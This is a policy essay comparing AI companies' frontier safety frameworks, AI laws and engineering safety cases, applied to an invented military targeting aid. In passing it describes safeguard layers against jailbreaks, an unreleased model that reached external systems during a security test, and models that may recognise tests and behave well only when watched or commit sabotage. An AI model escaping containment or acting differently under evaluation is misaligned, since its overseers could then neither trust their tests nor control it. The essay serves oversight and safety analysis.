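This argument may be right, but it departs from the older idea of tolerable risk. An aircraft manufacturer can't defend an unsafe design by saying that a competitor would build a worse one. Anthropic does keep some of the older approach. It promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

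The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a related complaint. It calls the update an improvement overall, but says that its new governance section is thin and that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

### From a biology test to a release

A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This kind of help is usually called CBRN uplift.

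Frontier developers' safety work starts with evaluation. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. According to the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, the internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, so it switched them on as a precaution.

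Anthropic (2026), on a page that tracks changes to the policy, still shows the plan for those protections from October 2024. It has four layers:

1. Access controls give vetted partners, such as safety testers, different safeguards from the general public.
2. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to spot dangerous material, read each request and each answer as the model writes it, and can cut the answer off.
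3. Slower monitoring goes over conversations afterward. In one version of the plan, a cheap model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one.
4. A response team looks for jailbreaks (tricks that get around the safeguards) and patches them.

Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to keep protections at least this strong. It recommends that all developers have a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment.

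The layers of safeguards in Anthropic's policy resemble the successive defenses around a nuclear reactor. But the policy has no equivalent of an engineer's safety integrity level, so it sets no limit on how often a classifier may miss a dangerous request. Attackers also adapt, so a measured failure rate may be wrong a few months later.

A model reaches a capability threshold by performing dangerous tasks correctly, so errors that would count against it in an ordinary reliability test make it safer for this purpose. For example, a model that confidently gives the wrong recipe for a nerve agent is safer than one that gives the right recipe. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracks. That inference is reasonable for weapons but not for use in a hospital, where the model's limitations are the hazard.

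### Thresholds that models have reached

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any category. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development at this point until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI specified stronger safeguards and released the model. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

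The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework did not specify the Critical safeguards, which still had to be written, so the company's decision to begin rewriting it as Astra approached the limit is less suspicious than it looks. But OpenAI did define the condition for release when it already had a model that would have to meet it.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to define precisely. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a 9-fold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In February 2026, the company found that ruling out that the threshold had been reached required more subjective judgments than it would like. It revised the definition in April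 and again in July, and acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into measurable terms.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. A system card dated the day before had found, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest model didn't meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the filing and the system card can both be right. The evaluation group METR had reviewed models from July and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

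*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 requires a delay only when Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Otherwise, the company decides whether to pause. The November pause therefore shows that Anthropic is willing to hold models back, but it is weaker evidence that crossing a threshold forces it to.

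### Where wrong answers and malfunctions belong

A developer may leave a harm out of these frameworks and still treat it as a safety concern. OpenAI says its wider "safety stack" addresses many harms that fall below its framework's threshold. In autumn 2026, its *Safety* news page listed protections for teenagers, a report on community safety and a new edition of the Model Spec (the company's description of how its models should behave). For non-catastrophic risks, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Google (2026) has separate rules on content such as medical information and material that endangers children.

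Google DeepMind uses the older vocabulary to describe its framework, saying the protocols ensure that its most advanced models "remain reliable, thoroughly tested, and aligned with human values". But the protocols themselves concern detecting and controlling severe risks, and they don't specify how often a model may give a wrong answer.

Results on ordinary errors usually appear in system cards. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini includes PersonQA, a test of factual questions about people. On this test, o3 made up an answer 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1, and o4-mini did so 48% of the time. OpenAI published these figures the day it released both models, one day after adopting version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The framework has no threshold for made-up answers, so the doubling of the rate from o1 to o3 didn't trigger any action under it.

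Such a result could in principle block a release today. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* promises that the company's safety reviews will formally treat hallucination (made-up answers), deception, reliability and personality as "blocking concerns". This is an important exception because it makes reliability part of the company's safety process. But OpenAI didn't set a numerical threshold for reliability, so outsiders can't check whether a chatbot is reliable enough to pass the review.

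Anthropic deals with high-stakes mistakes mainly by putting conditions on customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in effect since November 12, clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own. Earlier editions required a qualified professional to review the model's output in such fields. Such rules can stop a clinic from using Claude carelessly, but the clinic can't learn from them how often Claude is wrong. They also can't delay a new model's release, because they apply only once there is a customer.

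Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to treating malfunction as a reason to hold a model back. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings is structured much like a safety case, with eight main claims and evidence for each. The claims include that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the executives who approve the report also decide on deployment, so they could withhold a model if the findings were bad enough.

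However, the policy describes a specific kind of malfunction, in which AI systems carry out sabotage, for instance by manipulating how a company trains the next model. A model that misreads an X-ray isn't committing sabotage. The report also covers specific kinds of failure under unfamiliar conditions. It lists as limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some kinds of misalignment may emerge only in particular contexts. Both are cases of distributional shift, like the cleaning robot's move from a factory to an office. But the report focuses on a model that behaves well when someone is watching, and much less on one that hasn't seen a certain kind of X-ray before.

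### Why developers keep the scope narrow

Developers give severity as their main reason. OpenAI sets a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the risks it prioritizes most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". If a safety team has to review every complaint about a chatbot's tone, it may well miss a model that can design a virus.

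OpenAI's criteria also include irreversibility. If a model gives bad tax advice, the company can correct the model and the customer can file an amended return. Nobody can recall a released pathogen, so safeguards have to work before any harm occurs. This need to act in advance also explains why developers prefer thresholds based on a model's abilities, since they have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate a failure rate.

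Another, more implicit reason is that a model's developer can know more about some risks than others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the chance of someone using a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards, and that the chance of losing control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it. The developer is therefore well placed to measure and reduce both risks, but it can't foresee whether a customer will use the same model to write a wedding speech or check the design of a bridge. If safety depends on the setting, as Leveson argues, nobody can certify in advance that a general-purpose model is safe in every setting.

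(The essay traces Amodei's concern with AI risk back to work in 2016, with a link to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which left misuse out. In the 2026 essay, misuse comes first.)

These are good reasons for a separate policy on catastrophes, but less convincing reasons for publishing no reliability thresholds anywhere else. A valve maker doesn't know which plant will buy its valve either, but it still publishes the pressure and temperatures the valve can withstand. A developer could similarly publish error rates for stated tasks and conditions, and system cards already do some of this. The argument that developers don't know where their models will be used also fails when a developer signs a contract for a particular use, because it then knows the setting or can ask.

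Severity is also hard to judge when harm is spread across many users. If a billion people each asked a model ten medical questions a year, and one answer in 2 million contributed to a death, the model would contribute to 5,000 deaths a year. That is within OpenAI's range for severe harm, but the deaths would happen one at a time, in different places, and doctors and search engines probably cause similar ones. These numbers are invented, and a real estimate would have to subtract the lives that good answers save. Still, the criteria would probably exclude this harm however large it became, because it isn't new and the company could correct the model.

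### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI. SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows them most closely. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

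- given "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would, for a person, be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it, but they choose their own capability thresholds. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk or let California refuse permission to sell a model.

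New York's legislature passed its own version, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That text covered "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a CBRN weapon, or through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's. The amended act adopts the term "catastrophic risk" and a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

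The US military's system-safety standard also uses the word "catastrophic", with very different figures:

| | People harmed | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| US military standard, "catastrophic" | One death or permanent total disability | $10 million |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as first passed, "critical harm" | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion |
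| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

The purpose of the numbers matters more than their size. Under the military standard, an analyst still has to record and rate a hazard that could do no worse than break someone's arm. In SB 53 and OpenAI's framework, the figure decides whether the rules on catastrophic risk apply. The two laws also count only harm from a single event. The American nuclear advisers of 1980 gave extra weight to many deaths in one event, but SB 53's definition does not count deaths that occur in separate events.

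The laws cover smaller incidents than the companies' own definitions do. An incident that killed 60 people could fall under SB 53 but would be far too small for OpenAI's framework. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and addresses SB 53's numerical thresholds in separate compliance documents.

SB 53 also excludes some risks from its definition of catastrophic risk, including risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer that supplies the Department of Defense still has to publish a framework for its frontier models, but the framework doesn't have to cover what the department lawfully does with them. Those uses fall under federal law and the department's own rules, such as its system-safety standard and Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. Even without the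 exclusion, a state would have had little power to regulate the military.

The exclusion probably matters less than it seems to. Suppose an army uses a model to rank possible targets, and the model mistakes a factory full of workers for an arms depot. An officer approves the strike, and 60 people die. Even without the exclusion, SB 53's definition would not cover the error, because the model didn't act without human oversight, escape anyone's control, or help anyone build a CBRN weapon. The exclusion matters more for a fully autonomous weapon, because no officer would have approved the strike and one could at least ask whether the model had committed something like murder.

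### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk", for a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers who sign the code of practice, which explains how they can comply with the Act, must always assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. They have to set criteria for acceptable risk and may proceed only if the model meets them. This is closer to an engineer's risk threshold than anything in SB 53, though the developers again write the criteria.

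The EU code has already changed what OpenAI publicly covers. The company's first Preparedness Framework had a category for persuasion, which version 2 removed. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and belonged elsewhere in its safety work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, and noted that the old Critical threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with SB 53 and the EU code, and the risks it lists include harmful manipulation.

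European law also keeps the older meaning of safety. A separate part of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. These systems include AI that serves as a safety component in machinery or helps decide who gets a job. A dosing model that counts as a medical device could well come under these rules, although no frontier framework covers it. The Act therefore addresses catastrophic risk mostly in its rules for models and ordinary malfunction in those for systems in use.

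Neither set of rules covers an AI system built only for an army. Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private company. If someone later uses such a system for civilian work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion refers to AI *systems*, so on its wording a general-purpose model sold to both the public and an army still has to meet the rules on systemic risk. Targeting software that a contractor builds on that model doesn't have to meet the rules on accuracy and robustness.

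The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That leaves the reliability of military AI to national defense ministries and the law of armed conflict. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians would fail such a review, but the protocol doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

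## What safety cases, red-teaming and capability tests can show about a military system

International law sets no acceptable error rate for a weapon, so an army that buys an AI system has to decide how much error to accept and how to check for it. It can borrow methods from safety engineers, computer-security specialists and AI companies, but these groups sometimes use the same name for different methods.

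Suppose an army uses a language model as a targeting aid. (The system and its error rates are invented.) The model translates intercepted phone calls, picks out people and places, matches them against a database, and ranks the targets in a short summary. An officer reads the summary and approves or rejects each target. The aid is a decision-support system, which is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions while a person formally makes the decision.

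### The methods in their original settings

Regulators often base their approval of a system on its safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case for the targeting aid might claim that fewer than 1 in 100 recommendations are wrong and missed by the officer when trained staff use the aid on a certain kind of phone call in a certain region. Someone other than the person writing the safety case has to set that limit. The writer then breaks the claim into smaller ones, for example that the translations are accurate, the database is up to date and the officer has enough time to check the recommendations, and gives evidence for each.

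To find out what could go wrong, the author needs a hazard analysis. Khlaaf and Myers West name three established techniques:

- In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the design with prompt words such as "none", "more" and "late". If a report arrives late, the target may have moved and a family may have taken shelter in the building.
- A failure modes and effects analysis takes each part in turn and asks how it could fail and what would follow.
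- A fault tree starts from the accident, such as an approved strike on a wedding party, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Writing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that careful work would have exposed the danger. To counter this bias, some engineers now include "defeaters" in a safety case. These are specific reasons a claim might be false, which the author must rebut.

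TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose in its real setting. An army could verify that the aid translates 95% of test calls correctly. To validate it, the army would need to find out whether officers using it choose the right targets in warlike conditions. Military field testing ranges from war games and simulations to exercises with live forces, and testing continues once the system is in service.

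Red-teaming began as a military exercise in which one group of planners played the enemy. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organization to see whether its staff notice and respond. A red team for the targeting aid might plant fake phone calls that describe a clinic as a command post, then see whether anyone catches the deception before the clinic reaches the top of the list.

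### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) used the term "safety case" differently. One of its levels of protection for models with dangerous abilities was called "Safety case with red team validation". At that level, the company would set a robustness target for its safeguards "based on a safety case" and release the model only after showing that the safeguards met the target.

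Khlaaf and Myers West object that this gets the order wrong. A society first decides how much risk it will bear, analysts turn that tolerance into a threshold, and a safety case then shows whether a system meets it. If the maker of the targeting aid derived the threshold from its own safety case, it could find that 9% of the recommendations are wrong and conclude that a 10% error rate is acceptable. They also object to listing a safety case as a mitigation. Writing an argument that the aid is safe doesn't make its translations more accurate, although the analysis behind the argument may reveal what needs fixing.

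Part of this complaint may be about wording. Engineers derive targets for individual parts from an analysis of the whole system, which is how they assign a safety integrity level to an emergency shut-off. Google DeepMind may have meant something similar, since its stated aim in the same passage was to keep incidents "below a prespecified amount". But engineers begin with a tolerable accident rate for the whole plant, and the framework did not state that amount or name anyone outside the company who would set it.

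In the current version (3.1, April 2026), Google DeepMind instead defines a safety case as an assessable argument that severe risks from a model's critical capabilities "have been reduced to an acceptable level". The safety case now supplements an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and a governance body reviews it before release. This is close to the engineering definition and answers both objections to the old wording.

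The framework still doesn't quantify an acceptable level of risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Among other factors, it may consider whether competitors already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds less risk. A safety case for the targeting aid couldn't rely on that argument, because mistakenly killing a family is just as harmful if a rival's product would have made the same mistake.

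### Affirmative cases and strong arguments

Anthropic's earlier policy required an "affirmative case" once a model could automate enough AI research. Anthropic says this case had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and explain how the company had mitigated them. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize such claims for not specifying a use or a number. If a developer promises that a model won't "undermine" its safety measures or cause a "catastrophe", a reviewer needs to know what those words cover and how unlikely the developer claims these outcomes are.

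The current policy uses the phrase "affirmative case" only in its list of past changes. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a given harm won't become significantly more likely. It prefers this to a fixed list of controls because it can't yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need. It concedes that the main drawback is that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment. To address this, it would prefer that outside bodies judge whether the arguments are adequate.

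The section headings on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report express likelihood in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", so the complaint about numbers still applies. The lack of a specified use is a less serious problem than it was, because the report distinguishes the company's internal use of its models from customers' use and analyzes specific ways that each could lead to catastrophe.

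There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so including a figure such as 1 in 10,000 in these documents could give a guess false authority. American regulators also licensed nuclear plants for about two decades without calculating the remaining risk. These are fair reasons to leave numbers out of an argument about catastrophe, but they don't justify omitting them for the targeting aid, whose errors are frequent enough to count.

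In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI is more cautious about the term "safety case", calling such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal followed an incident in which an unreleased model reached external systems during a security test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A safety case for a training run can show that a model is unlikely to escape while the company builds it, but an army would need a separate case for using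 the finished model to pick targets.

### Red-teaming a model and red-teaming a system

In red-teaming, people or programs try to get harmful output from an AI model, and the developer uses the results to improve the safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think "stress-testing" is a better name, because the testers are looking for unusual inputs that make the model fail. They argue that red-teaming can't support a safety claim about a particular system, because it leaves out where that system operates and who could be harmed.

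For the targeting aid, they are right. A red team of this kind might spend weeks trying to get a nerve-agent recipe from the underlying model without planting a single fake phone call. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an idea of how thorough such work has become. The company aimed to find as many serious ways around its chemical and biological safeguards as the several hundred outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. By October 2026 it had built an automated system and considered the goal met, after comparing the system with bounties that ran from April to September. An army would learn from this that the safeguards had survived a hard search, but it would learn nothing about how the targeting aid handles mistranslated calls.

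Google DeepMind and Anthropic still red-team their own organizations in the older sense, so the complaint goes too far if it implies that developers have abandoned that meaning. Google DeepMind uses "red-teaming" for testing safeguards, but also for exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers trying to steal a model. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included simulated attacks by insiders and through suppliers. Neither company describes a similar exercise against a customer's system, which in this case would include the army's database and the officer.

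### Attempts to combine the two traditions

Several researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to advanced AI instead of choosing between the traditions. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisors judge it safe. The maker of the targeting aid could probably make a convincing argument of the first kind, since a model that only writes summaries has few ways to cause a civilization-scale catastrophe. That argument would be sound even if the aid recommended the wrong house every day.

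Britain's AI Security Institute has taken a similar approach. *Safety Cases at AISI* (2024), by Geoffrey Irving, defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The institute's early work concentrated on loss of control, where that context is often the developer's own computers.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at York, comes closer to what an army would need. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper places claims about a frontier model inside a safety case for the whole system, including its users and the place where they use it. An argument about the model's hidden abilities would be one branch of the case for the targeting aid, alongside branches on translation and the officer's workload.

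Khlaaf and Myers West accept that this work makes general safety arguments easier to verify, but they object that it contains no concrete risk thresholds and lets "AI advisors" decide how much risk is acceptable. The worry about advisors is reasonable, because a machine's approval can't replace a public decision about how many deaths to tolerate. The complaint about thresholds is less convincing. They say elected bodies and the public should set thresholds, so it seems unfair to fault engineers for not setting them.

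In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assume that nobody understands a neural network well enough to certify it like a conventional critical component. They therefore want designers to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can check thoroughly. For the targeting aid, one such guard might be a short program that blocks any coordinates on a list of hospitals and schools, whatever the model recommends. An engineer could verify that program in full, but it would not protect an ordinary apartment block, or a hospital missing from an outdated list. Bloomfield and Rushby recognize the general difficulty that many guards need AI themselves to perceive their surroundings.

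Khlaaf has also used capability tests as part of a hazard analysis. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf and four co-authors describe a hazard analysis built at OpenAI for Codex, a model that writes computer code. They looked for technical, social, political and economic hazards, and used tests of how well Codex handled increasingly complex instructions to inform the search. Khlaaf and Myers West cite this work when they concede that applying safety thinking to capability tests can be constructive, but they object to using the tests as a substitute for hazard analysis.

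### How errors add up in the targeting aid

Suppose each of the aid's four steps (translating, extracting, matching and ranking) is right 95% of the time, and an error at any step makes the recommendation wrong. If the errors are independent, all four steps are right about 81.5% of the time (0.95⁴), so about 185 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the officer catches half of those, about 93 remain.

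This calculation is a small fault tree. An error at any of the four steps is enough to produce a wrong recommendation, but a wrong target passes review only if the officer also fails to catch the error.

Khlaaf and Myers West warn that errors will accumulate in this way along a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. In an interview with Democracy Now!, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (August 2026), Khlaaf described military AI as a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws.

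The assumption of independence is doubtful, but dropping it doesn't necessarily raise the total. The number of wrong recommendations would be 50 if the same 50 difficult calls caused an error at every step, and 200 if no call caused more than one error. The figure of 185 is therefore near the top of the possible range, as long as each step is right 95% of the time.

Errors that share a cause can also do damage in other ways. If a noisy line or an unfamiliar dialect causes most of the errors, one district could receive far more than its share of wrong strikes while the average error rate looks acceptable. The aid may also produce three reports based on the same mistranslated call, which an officer could easily mistake for three independent sources that agree.

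Some errors also consistently skew results in one direction. Khlaaf and Myers West cite press reporting on an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians were near a target from nearby cell-tower data. It didn't account for phones switched off or children without phones. These omissions always lower the estimate, so they don't cancel out over many strikes as random errors might.

Accuracy may also fall below 95% during a war. Enemies change their code words and people flee to new places, so a model that did well on last year's calls has to process unfamiliar speech. If accuracy at each step fell to 85%, about 478 in 1,000 recommendations would be wrong. Neural networks often handle new material, so Khlaaf and Myers West go too far when they argue that these models can't solve tasks outside their training data at all. But an army can't know in advance how well this model will handle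 it.

Independence matters for arguments about catastrophe too. In its headings, Anthropic's risk report rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" overall, but only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of the four supporting lines of evidence. Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, provided they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them could weaken more than one of these arguments at once.

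### Will the officer catch the errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with a computerized aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed its incorrect recommendations even when their other instruments, which were fully reliable, contradicted it.

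Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

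If the officer caught errors at those rates, about 100 to 148 of the 185 wrong recommendations would remain, compared with 93 in the original calculation. The rates can't be applied directly to the officer, because a radiologist looks at the scan itself and usually has more time than an officer in a battle. But they suggest that it is optimistic to assume the officer catches half of the errors.

There is less evidence from military settings. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, not officers, but the result suggests that a short introductory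 course could make overreliance worse.

The officer's catch rate also depends on what the aid displays. An officer who knows the area may notice that a target on the list makes no sense, but has little chance of catching a mistranslation, because the summary is in fluent English and the original call isn't on the screen. So the errors that remain after review will tend to be the ones that look most plausible.

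Time is another limit. Reading 1,000 recommendations at one minute each takes almost 17 hours. Checking each one against the original recordings might take half an hour, or 500 hours in total. An army that buys the aid to choose targets faster is unlikely to set aside that much time.

Improving the model may help more than relying on the officer. If each step were right 99% of the time, only about 39 recommendations in 1,000 would be wrong, and a complacent officer who caught just a fifth of them would leave about 32. The US military's system-safety standard likewise ranks design changes first and procedures, such as an officer's review, last.

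### How much testing a threshold needs

Suppose the army decides that no more than 1% of recommendations may be wrong after review. The number of trials it needs comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, that chance must be no more than 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

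As with safety integrity levels, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, the 1% limit takes about 470 trials in total.

Proving that a system is good takes far more work than exposing a bad one. A model that is wrong 18.5% of the time has about a 1 in 500 chance of getting through 30 trials without an error. An army that can't run 30,000 trials can still run 30, and would probably find out within a week or two that this aid isn't ready.

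The formula assumes that each trial is independent and resembles real use, and both conditions are hard to meet in war:

- **The right answer may be unknown.** After a strike, nobody may be able to establish who was in the building. If the army's records count every dead man as a fighter, the aid will score well by repeating the army's mistakes.
- **The enemy reacts.** A brake doesn't try to fool the engineers who test it, but an enemy who learns how the aid works can plant calls to mislead it.
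- **Old cases may not represent the next war.** The army has recordings from past conflicts, in other places and perhaps other languages.
- **Trials overlap.** Three hundred calls from one town during one week may amount to only a few dozen independent cases.
- **Updates reset the count.** A new version of the model may translate differently, so earlier results support it only in part.

The army can reduce these problems by running the aid alongside its ordinary analysts for several months without acting on its recommendations. If experts need two hours to establish the right answer in each case, 300 cases take 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one person. At the same pace, 30,000 cases would take almost 29 years. The army can therefore test a limit of 1% directly, but for 0.01% it would have to rely mostly on analysing the design, which is difficult when the main component is a neural network.

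Whether to compare the aid with people is also disputed. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That seems too strict for a tool that takes over work from human analysts. If those analysts choose the wrong target 25% of the time, an army has some reason to prefer an aid that is wrong 18.5% of the time. But the comparison also has to include the number of targets. At these rates, analysts who propose 50 targets a month make about 12 mistakes, while an aid that proposes 1,000 makes 185. An army using the aid could therefore kill more people by mistake despite the lower error rate, so it needs an absolute limit on mistakes as well as a comparison with analysts.

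### What the army can learn from each method

Suppose a company has tested its AI model for CBRN uplift, meaning how much the model helps people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the army has carried out a hazard analysis of a targeting aid built on that model.

| Question | CBRN test | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone make a biological weapon? | Yes, this is its purpose | Analysts can list the danger but need the test to measure it |
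| How dangerous would a stolen copy be? | Partly, by measuring what a thief could get from it | Partly, by tracing how a theft could happen and what it would expose |
| How could a wrong target reach the officer? | No | Yes |
| How often would one get past the officer? | No | Only with results from realistic trials |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No | No, someone with authority has to decide |

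The CBRN test is useful to the army because enemy soldiers might capture a laptop with the model on it, or a soldier might misuse the model. A hazard analysis of the aid starts from its intended use, so it could easily miss how a terrorist could use the same model.

A hazard analysis may also overlook the possibility that a model will behave well in trials and differently in service, because engineers don't normally have to consider whether a part such as a valve can detect an inspection. Anthropic already assesses its models for sabotage, and expects that this threat may eventually apply to AI in government. An army that takes the possibility seriously should list it as a hazard and ask the developer for evidence.

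A good CBRN result is very little evidence that the targeting aid is safe. Google DeepMind deems a model acceptable under its framework if the model reaches none of the capability levels, reasoning that it shouldn't be able to contribute much to severe harm. A model that meets this condition because it is bad at chemistry may also translate Arabic badly. The company reassesses an updated model only if its abilities have materially increased, so an update that made the translations worse wouldn't trigger a new assessment. It also treats small, private deployments as potentially much less risky than public ones. That makes sense for weapons recipes, which are more dangerous when more people can request them, but a targeting aid with a single customer can be deadlier than a public chatbot.

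The safeguards against CBRN misuse could create a hazard. Suppose an intercepted call mentions nerve agent stored under a warehouse, and a filter designed to block dangerous chemistry removes that line from the summary. The filter would pass a CBRN test, but an officer who doesn't know about the nerve agent could approve a strike on the warehouse that releases it into the next street.

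## The argument that the new meaning lowered the bar for military use

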